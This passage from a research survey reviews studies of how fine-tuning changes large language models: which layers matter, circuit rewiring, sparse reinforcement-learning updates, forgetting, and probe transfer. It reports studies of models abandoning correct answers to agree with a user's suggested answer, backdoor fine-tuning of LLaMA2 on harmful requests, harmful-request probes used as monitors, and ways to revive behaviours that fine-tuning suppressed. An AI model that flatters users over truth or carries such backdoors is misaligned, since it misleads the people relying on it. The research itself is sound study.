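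Li and colleagues kept the 400 highest-scoring edges for each task. Feeding corrupted values through those edges lowered performance by 79% to 86%, depending on the model and task. Doing the same with 400 random edges lowered it by 44% to 67%. The method finds important edges, but corrupting random ones lowered performance more than half as much in every case.

The important edges clustered in a few layers, and these were often not the layers whose attention patterns had changed most. Li and colleagues conclude that the size of a change is only weakly correlated with its importance for the task. They base this on plots of attention changes and attribution scores, without a correlation coefficient, so the evidence is fairly rough.

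Feature reuse would predict some mismatch. Attribution scores describe the finished network, so a layer can score highly because pretraining had already made it useful for the task, even if fine-tuning did not change it. CKA compares activations, and those near the top accumulate the effects of changes in all the layers below, so a low CKA there doesn't show which weights changed or which computations the task needs. This accumulation weakens conclusions drawn from similarity scores alone, including the RSA results on BERT, but not those from freezing layers.

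Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on one task usually hurt performance on a very different one, and hurt it more when the two tasks shared more of their important edges. Freezing the shared components during fine-tuning improved performance on the other task in all nine combinations they tested, by 2% to 84% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. They report only the other task's results, so it is unclear how much freezing hurt the task being learned.

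### Undoing fine-tuning a few layers at a time

A more direct way to locate the important changes is to reverse them. Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned five models on five datasets each. They restored the original weights of a few neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much the test loss rose. Ranked by this rise, each model's layers fell in a similar order across datasets, with average rank correlations between 0.61 and 0.87.

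They could also predict this order before fine-tuning by averaging each layer's CKA with the layers just above and below it. A low average marks a change-point layer, where the activations shift sharply between layers. In LLaMA2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, the sharpest shifts came between layers 8 and 14. Across the five models and five datasets, the rank correlation between this average and the rise in loss ranged from −0.51 to −0.97, so restoring the layers with the sharpest shifts tended to do the most harm.

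The changes that mattered most were therefore in the lower middle layers of LLaMA2-7B-Chat, whereas BERT could learn MNLI with its lower ten layers frozen. Part of the rise in loss may come from broken co-adaptation, which Yosinski and colleagues also found strongest in the middle of a network.

Two other tests avoid this problem. In the first, training only the five layers with the sharpest shifts lowered the loss faster than training the five with the smallest shifts, and nearly as fast as training all the layers. In the second, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B-Chat on data containing a backdoor. The attack succeeded on 35.0% of harmful requests after full fine-tuning, 17.7% when they froze the five layers with the smallest shifts, and 9.0% when they froze the five with the sharpest.

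The pattern nearly disappeared in the base version of LLaMA-2-7B, where the correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15. The five models that showed it had all already been fine-tuned to follow instructions. Change-point layers may therefore predict where a second round of fine-tuning matters but not where the first does.

### Connections between components

Earlier studies of circuits, sets of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation, found that fine-tuning mostly strengthens existing circuits. But those studies often used tasks that the models already did well. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose arithmetic tasks that the models did badly at first. Full fine-tuning raised accuracy on extending number sequences, for example, from 15.7% to 91.5%.

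Their main analysis followed Pythia-1.4B, a model with 1.4 billion weights, through fine-tuning with LoRA. At each checkpoint, they used a variant of edge attribution patching to find a circuit made of the top 5% of edges. These circuits accounted for at least 77% of the model's performance on the task, even before fine-tuning. They then calculated a change rate

Δ = (1/n) Σ Δs / S₀

where Δs is the number of edges (or nodes) that enter or leave the circuit between two checkpoints, S₀ is the number in the first circuit, and the sum covers n such steps. On three tasks, the rate for edges was two to three times the rate for nodes. Most of the edge changes were in the middle layers, and the lowest layers hardly changed.

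Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly rewires connections between components. The ratio of edge change to node change is weak evidence for that on its own, because a circuit's nodes can hardly change if it already includes most of the available nodes. For example, fine-tuning could replace half the edges in a circuit with ten nodes and 12 edges, and the circuit could still include the same ten nodes. Even randomly reshuffling the edges would produce a ratio well above one.

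Better evidence comes from using the edge changes to improve training. Wang and colleagues compared giving a higher LoRA rank to the five layers whose edges had changed most with giving it to five random layers. Both versions trained the same number of weights. The table gives average accuracy over five seeds.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | Higher rank in random layers | Higher rank where edges changed most |
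|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 18.3 | 77.5 | 82.7 |
| Multiplication and division | 39.8 | 95.5 | 96.0 |
| Number sequences | 15.7 | 81.7 | 92.2 |
| Least common multiple | 18.8 | 90.4 | 92.6 |
| Linear functions | 32.0 | 97.7 | 99.4 |

Choosing the layers by their edge changes helped on every task, though by only half a point on multiplication and division. The edge changes therefore identify layers where the model benefits from extra capacity, but an engineer has to fine-tune the model once to find them.

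### Sparse updates in reinforcement learning

The methods discussed so far are forms of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a network to imitate correct answers. Developers of large language models also use reinforcement learning. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after each kind of training. They count preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, as reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

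Reinforcement learning changed few weights, and nearly every weight matrix had a similar share of them, except in the normalization layers, which hardly changed. The updates also had more than 99% of the highest possible rank, unlike LoRA's low-rank updates.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models matched the first ones in 94.0% and 90.5% of their weights, and scored as well or better on every test. The model still used the frozen weights, as in SliceFine, so this does not show that it would work without them. Two runs with different seeds shared 60.5% of their changed weights, compared with 36.7% expected by chance, so the pretrained model partly determines which weights change.

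They attribute the sparsity mainly to training data that resemble what the model would already write. After supervised fine-tuning on correct answers that a model had generated itself, 91.2% of its weights were unchanged. In two models that had preference training on less familiar text, only about 7% of the weights were unchanged.

Some of the apparent sparsity comes from rounding. These models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two or three significant digits of precision. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart. With a learning rate of 0.000003, a typical update changes a weight by about 0.000003, so the stored value changes only after about 20 steps in the same direction. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) finds that most updates at such learning rates are too small to change the 16-bit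 weights, although a 32-bit copy accumulates them. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports the same for a model with 30 billion weights, where the sparsity appeared when the software converted the weights to 16 bits.

The count also depends on how close two values must be to be treated as equal. Mukherjee and colleagues allowed a difference of up to 0.00001 and reported results for stricter limits in an appendix.

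| Model | Unchanged, difference up to 0.00001 | Unchanged, difference up to 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Eurus 7B | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | 80.8% | 52.5% |

*The Path Not Taken* (2025) counts unchanged weights with a rule designed for bfloat16. It finds that 36% to 92% of weights stay the same after reinforcement learning, compared with typically 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. The contrast is therefore real, but many of the "unchanged" weights probably changed by amounts too small to store.

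### Models that keep their output layer

A classifier built on BERT gets a new output layer, but a generative language model usually keeps its pretrained one, which converts the last layer's activations into a probability for each possible next word. Because pretraining has already fitted this layer to the features, the distortion theorem of Kumar and colleagues suggests that fine-tuning should distort a generative model's features less than a classifier's. This is an inference, since the proof covers only a network with two linear layers.

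But a variant of the earlier example shows that a trained output layer may not remove the problem. Pretraining has again produced the feature x₁ + x₂, and the trained output weight is 1. The new task is to compute 1.5(x₁ + x₂), and the only training point is (1, 0), with label 1.5. Fine-tuning still keeps v² − b₁² constant, where v is the output weight and b₁ is the feature's weight on x₁.

| Starting output weight | Final v | Final b₁ | Answer on (0, 1), correct value 1.5 |
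|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the new task first (1.5) | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Kept from pretraining (1) | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.44 | 1.04 |

Starting from the pretrained output weight makes the error about 40% smaller than starting from zero, but only starting from the weight fitted to the new task avoids the error. The features change more when the new task is further from what the output layer already does.

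Nam and colleagues found a similar pattern with CLIP. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on unfamiliar pictures even when it started from the text-based task head, though starting the head from zeros was worse.

Some researchers do attach a new task head to a generative model. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, did this with four small models to find which words in a sentence answer questions such as "Who took a walk?". In the largest model, full fine-tuning scored 65.8 and training with frozen transformer layers scored 44.7. The deepest layers changed most, and their CKA fell to between 0.25 and 0.49 across the four models. The task scores come from familiar data, where Kumar and colleagues also expect full fine-tuning to do better, so they do not test the prediction about unfamiliar data.

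### Longer pretraining and worse fine-tuning

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) come closer to such a test in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They took versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about 1 billion weights, from different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. They then tested each one on following instructions and on unrelated benchmarks of reasoning and question answering, which they treat as OOD data.

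Before fine-tuning, more pretraining always improved performance. After fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, it did about as well as the version pretrained on 1.5 trillion. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not see it in 7-billion-weight OLMo models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

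The saved versions also differed in their final learning rates, because the rate fell during pretraining. To remove that difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained much smaller models themselves, lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. When they added random noise to the weights, the same amount of noise raised perplexity on web text more in models with longer pretraining. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also raised perplexity more in those models.

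Suppose extra pretraining lowers a model's perplexity from 40 to 38 but raises the perplexity added by later weight changes from 3 to 6. After those changes, the model's perplexity is 44 instead of 43, even though it was lower before them. Smaller weight changes do less damage, so it takes more pretraining before further pretraining begins to hurt.

Work on image networks had given little reason to expect this, although Liu, Long and colleagues had reported that transfer eventually got worse with longer pretraining. The distortion theorem does not predict it either, since it does not address how the length of pretraining affects a network's sensitivity to changes in its weights.

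Springer and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning distorts pretrained knowledge, citing Kumar and colleagues. But random noise added to the weights involves no training data or task head, so it cannot cause the mismatch between familiar and unfamiliar inputs described in Kumar and colleagues' theorem. A general sensitivity to weight changes would explain both the noise and the fine-tuning results. Comparing full fine-tuning with training only the output layer, at each stage of pretraining, could separate the two explanations.

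### Probes that survive fine-tuning

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tests whether a classifier trained on a model's activations still works after fine-tuning changes the model's features. Tsatsos trained linear probes on the activations of four base models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, to detect harmful requests. He then applied the probes unchanged to two fine-tuned versions of each model, the developer's chat model and one trained on reasoning examples written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model.

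The XSTest training prompts include safe questions with alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?". Tsatsos found that the direction between the average activations for safe and unsafe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees in the successors. Yet the probes' AUC, the probability of ranking an unsafe prompt above a safe one, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On 2,474 prompts from other sources, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

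A linear probe responds only to movement along its own direction, so activations can change a lot without affecting its output. If rotation alone had reduced the separation between safe and unsafe prompts, the probes would have kept a share of that separation equal to the cosine of the rotation angle, or 82% to 86% in the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's examples. They kept 88% to 98%. The size of the rotation also did not predict the change in AUC, so a large change in activations does not show that an old classifier has stopped working.

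Tsatsos left out models trained with reinforcement learning alone because their activations had hardly changed. Those activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's examples. This agrees with the small weight changes Mukherjee and colleagues measured.

The probes may have transferred partly because they relied on simple cues. On the prompts from other sources, they beat a classifier that used only the text by as little as 0.03 in AUC, and they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. AUC also measures only how prompts are ranked, so if fine-tuning raised every prompt's score by the same amount, the AUC would stay the same, but a monitor with a fixed threshold would flag more harmless requests.

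## Do pretrained abilities survive fine-tuning in large language models?

Merchant and colleagues concluded from probes that BERT kept most of its linguistic information through fine-tuning, even when its answers seemed to rely on shortcuts. Whether abilities survive matters in practice for large language models, because developers fine-tune them partly to stop unwanted behaviour. If the ability behind the behaviour survives, someone may be able to bring the behaviour back.

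### Early signs that abilities survive

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, used simple tasks so that they knew which abilities each network had. In one task, a small transformer learned to count how often a symbol occurs in a string, and was then fine-tuned to count a different symbol. Pruning and probes showed that the old ability usually remained under a "wrapper", a small change that redirected the output, and a little further training revived it. Shortcuts in the fine-tuning data could also hide an ability. Some networks had learned in pretraining to count both symbols almost perfectly. After fine-tuning on examples that all contained a shortcut to the answer, they counted the second symbol correctly in 100% of test strings with the shortcut but only 14% of those without it.

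In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in a working language model, Llama-7B. They tested entity tracking, in which the model reads that the apple is in box A and the key is in box B, then has to say what box B contains. They located the circuit for this task in the original model and then examined fine-tuned versions, some of which had trained on mathematics and did the task much better. Mostly the same circuit performed the task in every version, by tracking the position of the correct item in the text. Inside the fine-tuned models, the original circuit alone did better than the whole original model. Prakash and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to better handling of positions. However, the original model could already do the task to some extent, which is when reuse is most likely.

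Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding catastrophic forgetting in language models via implicit inference*, proposed that a model may seem to forget a task because it treats the task as a different one. They pretrained a small transformer on linear regression problems, each given as a list of examples in the prompt. In some problems the weights w came from a fixed set, and in others they could take any value. Fine-tuning on the fixed-set problems made the network worse at the others, because it treated too many of them as if their weights came from the set. Multiplying every answer y = w·x in the prompt by 10, for example, gives a problem with weights 10w, which no longer resemble those in the set. The network then went back to the method it had used before fine-tuning, and dividing its answer by 10 gave a good solution to the original problem. In large language models,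 translating a prompt into a language that was rare in the fine-tuning data similarly recovered some abilities.

### Losing a behaviour before losing the representation

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, measured how long a hidden ability lasts. They generated their network's training data from an artificial grammar so that they would know exactly what it had learned.

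The grammar builds sequences of 16 symbols. It starts with one of 24 symbols and replaces it with a pair, then replaces each symbol in that pair with another pair, and so on for four levels in total. In the main experiment, each symbol had six possible pairs at each level, which worked like synonyms. No pair belongs to two different symbols, so the 16 symbols always determine the first one. The grammar allows about 11 trillion sequences.

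Luo and colleagues pretrained a transformer with 12.6 million weights to predict the next symbol. They then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only three of the six pairs for each symbol. They made three measurements during fine-tuning:

1. They counted how often the network used a deleted pair in sequences it generated.
2. They replaced a kept pair in an input with a deleted synonym and compared the network's activations for the two versions. A score near 1 means that the network still represents the two pairs in the same way.
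3. They tested how well the network predicted the last symbol when earlier parts of the sequence contained deleted pairs.

The share of deleted pairs in generated sequences soon fell from one half to nearly zero. The similarity score stayed close to 1 for orders of magnitude more training steps before it declined, and predictions after deleted pairs got worse at about the same time. So for a long period, the network could still interpret rules it had stopped using.

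The two kinds of loss depended differently on the learning rate. Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step. If the changes all have the same sign, the weight moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If their signs vary at random, they mostly cancel, and the distance is about η√t. To move a distance d, a weight therefore needs about d/η steps in the first case and (d/η)² in the second. For a distance of 0.01, this gives:

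| Learning rate | Steps if all changes have the same sign | Steps if signs are random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 33 | 1,100 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.00003 | 330 | 110,000 |

Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the network at these three rates. The time until it stopped generating deleted pairs varied with 1/η, and the time until its representations declined varied with 1/η². They conclude that a consistent gradient suppresses the behaviour, while accumulated noise from the random choice of training examples erodes the representations. Late in training, the distance of the weights from their pretrained values also grew in proportion to √t, as expected from random movement.

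The slow decline in the representations might instead have come from continued pressure against the deleted pairs. When the loss was changed to ignore symbols the network already considered very unlikely, the rate of deleted pairs levelled off at a small value, but the representations declined on the same schedule as before.

Pulling the weights toward their pretrained values, as L2-SP does, delayed the decline, and a strong enough pull prevented it throughout runs of up to 10 million steps. Weight decay could make the decline come sooner. Neither method changed how quickly the network stopped producing deleted pairs. Penalizing distance from the pretrained weights can therefore preserve a representation without preserving the behaviour that depended on it.

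The researchers explain the speed of suppression less completely. Pairs at the lowest level of the grammar disappeared first, and with three pairs kept, each higher level took about √3 times as long as the one below. Their theory, which treats the network as a linear output layer on fixed features, is that the first gradient step is weaker for higher levels because a symbol there gives less information about the next visible symbol. But a linearized version of the network, once trained, matched the timing of the real one only at the lowest level and was slower at the others. Some change in the features therefore helps to suppress the behaviour, even though the representations of deleted pairs stay intact.

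Luo and colleagues also tried to restore the deleted pairs. Giving the network the first half of a sequence that contained deleted pairs did not make it use them in the second half, but retraining on the full grammar did. While the representations were intact, the network relearned the upper three levels faster than a randomly initialized network learned them. After the representations had declined, it kept this advantage only at the top level. But relearning had begun to slow before the representations declined, because fine-tuning kept making the deleted pairs less probable, so slow relearning is poor evidence that a representation is gone. These relearning results come from a single random seed.

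BERT researchers seldom separated behaviour from representation in this way. Merchant and colleagues tested what a fine-tuned BERT still represented, while Mosbach and colleagues tested whether it could still predict hidden words. Their results appear to disagree, as one would expect if fine-tuned networks lose behaviour before they lose representations. Researchers also fine-tuned BERT at low learning rates, which should delay the loss of representations, but the number of steps before that loss varies too much between networks to say how close BERT came to it.

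### English, French and Python

The same separation appeared in ordinary text. Luo and colleagues pretrained a model with 34 million weights on documents in which each sentence was randomly in English or French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped generating French well before step 100 of fine-tuning.

One test of whether the model still represented French was to compare its activations for normal sentences with those for the same sentences with their words shuffled. If the two are similar, the model no longer distinguishes sense from nonsense. The similarity rose quickly only after about 100 steps of fine-tuning on English. Retraining on both languages gave a consistent result. A model fine-tuned for 100 steps or fewer recovered French almost immediately, whereas after 1,000 steps or more, recovery took nearly as long as in a model that had never seen French. Results were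 similar when the model was fine-tuned on French instead of English, and when the two languages were English and Turkish, which have less grammar in common.

In this model the representations did not last long. One hundred steps covered about 3.3 million tokens, a thousandth of the pretraining data, so an ordinary fine-tuning run could easily continue past the point where French was lost. Luo and colleagues did not vary the learning rate, so the experiment supports the claimed order of the two losses but not the explanation of their timing. They also fine-tuned two Qwen coding models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, on Python files that used only one style of indentation or string formatting. These larger models showed a similar separation only in some cases.

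### A circuit that assistant training activates

Most BERT studies only compared activations or trained probes. Few intervened in the network to find out which parts caused a behaviour, though Kovaleva and colleagues disabled attention heads and Mosbach and colleagues restored pretrained layers.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, used interventions to study why models abandon correct answers. A model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly may switch to option B if the user adds "I think the answer is B." A common explanation is that models learn to do this when they are trained to be agreeable assistants. The researchers tested four kinds of misleading cue, including a false earlier answer attributed to the model and an irrelevant fact about a wrong option.

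Researchers used activation patching on questions where a cue had changed a model's answer from correct to incorrect. They replaced the output of one attention head with its output on the same question without the cue, and checked whether the correct answer returned. They ranked the heads by how often it did, then patched the top eight together, mostly on answer changes they had not used for the ranking. This reversed 69% to 92% of the changes in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, while patching eight random heads reversed at most 8%. In the two models tested, heads chosen using three kinds of cue also reversed 60% to 98% of the changes caused by the fourth kind. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the effect was spread over more heads.

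If assistant training had built cue-following into these heads, restoring their pretrained weights should remove it. Gupta and colleagues copied the pretrained query weights, which help determine where a head attends, and the output weights into assistant-trained models. The models followed the cues about as often as before. In Tulu-3-8B, built on Llama-3.1-8B, the share of cued answers went from 80% to 81–82%. Copying the assistant model's early layers into the pretrained model did raise cue-following, so copied weights can change this behaviour. But the test restored only some of each head's weights, and a copied head still receives its inputs from the other layers of the model it is copied into.

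Pretrained models had looked less susceptible to the cues partly because people tested them in chat format, where four of six rarely answered correctly and so had few correct answers to change. In plain text, the pretrained models often followed the cues, and assistant training significantly reduced this in four of the six.

Gupta and colleagues then fine-tuned pretrained Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no cues. They tested the fine-tuned model in chat format on 400 questions for which an assistant model had switched to the cued answer.

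| Training | Cued answer chosen | Answer changes reversed by patching the eight heads |
|---|---|---|
| Full assistant training, 939,000 examples | 80% | – |
| 200 general assistant examples | 86–94% | 54–73% |
| 200 code examples | 81–91% | 37–58% |

The models trained on the general examples answered only about half of the questions correctly without a cue, compared with 73% for the fully trained model, so the comparison is not quite even. But 200 examples that never mention cues are unlikely to have built a new mechanism for following them. Even without this training, putting eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question raised the pretrained model's rate from 22% to 69%. The same text without the chat roles that mark who is speaking had no such effect.

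Reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, then made the cues more influential. In 12 of 13 comparisons, cues raised the probability of the wrong answer more in the final checkpoint than in the one after preference training. For cues that suggested an answer, the researchers swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between these two checkpoints, in both Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B. This moved the cues' influence in each checkpoint 61% to 73% of the way to its level in the other. Swapping six random layers, excluding those known to matter, moved it less than 30% of the way. An earlier set of random controls had failed the standard the researchers set in advance for Tulu, because some of the sets included a layer with an important attention head.

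These results fit the reweighting account well, but almost all the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. When models wrote free-form answers, patching the heads reversed only 16% of the changes in Gemma-2-2b and 7% in Llama-3.1-8B, where random heads reversed up to 5%.

### Tasks that the pretrained model cannot do

*Beyond Static Interpretability* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) argues that a pretrained model has no mechanism for a new task. It tests this using a common fine-tuning method, in which an engineer identifies the parts of a model that matter for a task and then trains only those. An earlier paper with several of the same researchers, *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), argued that mechanisms found before training are a poor guide to it.

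Chen, Zhu and Wang fine-tuned Mistral-7B on arithmetic problems and compared several ways of identifying which parts of the model were most important to train. One method identified them from the pretrained model, and another from a trial run on 1% of the data at 1% of the normal learning rate. Their own method extrapolated from that trial to estimate which parts would matter after full training. They then either updated only the 20% of weights rated most important or gave important weight matrices a higher LoRA rank.

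| Basis for choosing | Accuracy, top 20% of weights | Accuracy, higher LoRA rank |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.8 | 76.4 |
| Pretrained model | 55.8 | 83.5 |
| Model after the trial run | 87.2 | 99.6 |
| Extrapolation from the trial run | 98.8 | 100.0 |

The pretrained model was clearly a worse guide than a slightly trained one, but still better than chance. The methods differed much less on language tasks that the model could learn more easily, such as judging sentiment. Ordinary fine-tuning of every weight reached only 15.7% on arithmetic, which suggests that the training settings suited it badly and may partly explain the gaps.

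The main evidence that the mechanism was absent is the model's low accuracy before fine-tuning. This evidence is weak, because the pretrained models of Gupta and colleagues also did badly in chat format even though they already had the attention heads for following cues. The arithmetic questions made the model choose a letter from a list with nonsense options, which may also have hidden some ability. A trial run with such small updates also seems unlikely to build a new mechanism, though it could show where one will form. Patching parts of the fine-tuned model into the pretrained one would test more directly whether the pretrained model had usable pieces of the mechanism.

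### Do circuits belong to particular tasks?

Finding the same circuit before and after fine-tuning is good evidence of reuse only if the circuit is specific to the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether circuits are task-specific in five models on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each example, they selected the top 10% of attention heads and feed-forward networks, ranked by estimated effect on the answer. They defined a task's circuit as the components selected in at least half of its examples.

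These circuits were consistent, with a median of 89% of each example's components belonging to the task's circuit. But they were hardly specific to their tasks, since disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than disabling another task's. When the circuits were made of single neurons instead of whole components, the gap rose to 29 points, but only about 4% of the neurons important for one example belonged to the task's circuit.

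Which components a circuit contained depended more on the method used to find it than on the task. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of components they shared by the total number of distinct components in the two. Circuits found with the same method for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, which means about 72 shared components if each circuit has 100. Circuits found with two different methods for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, or about 37 shared components.

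Li and Subramani's results provide a baseline needed for comparing models before and after fine-tuning, though they did not make that comparison themselves. If circuits for addition and science questions overlap this much, a large overlap between the pretrained and fine-tuned circuits for one task is weak evidence that the model still does the task in the same way. The objection applies most to circuits that include feed-forward networks, which made up 14 of the 17 components that all six tasks shared in Llama-3.2-3B. It applies less to Gupta and colleagues, who intervened on a few attention heads and compared them with random ones.
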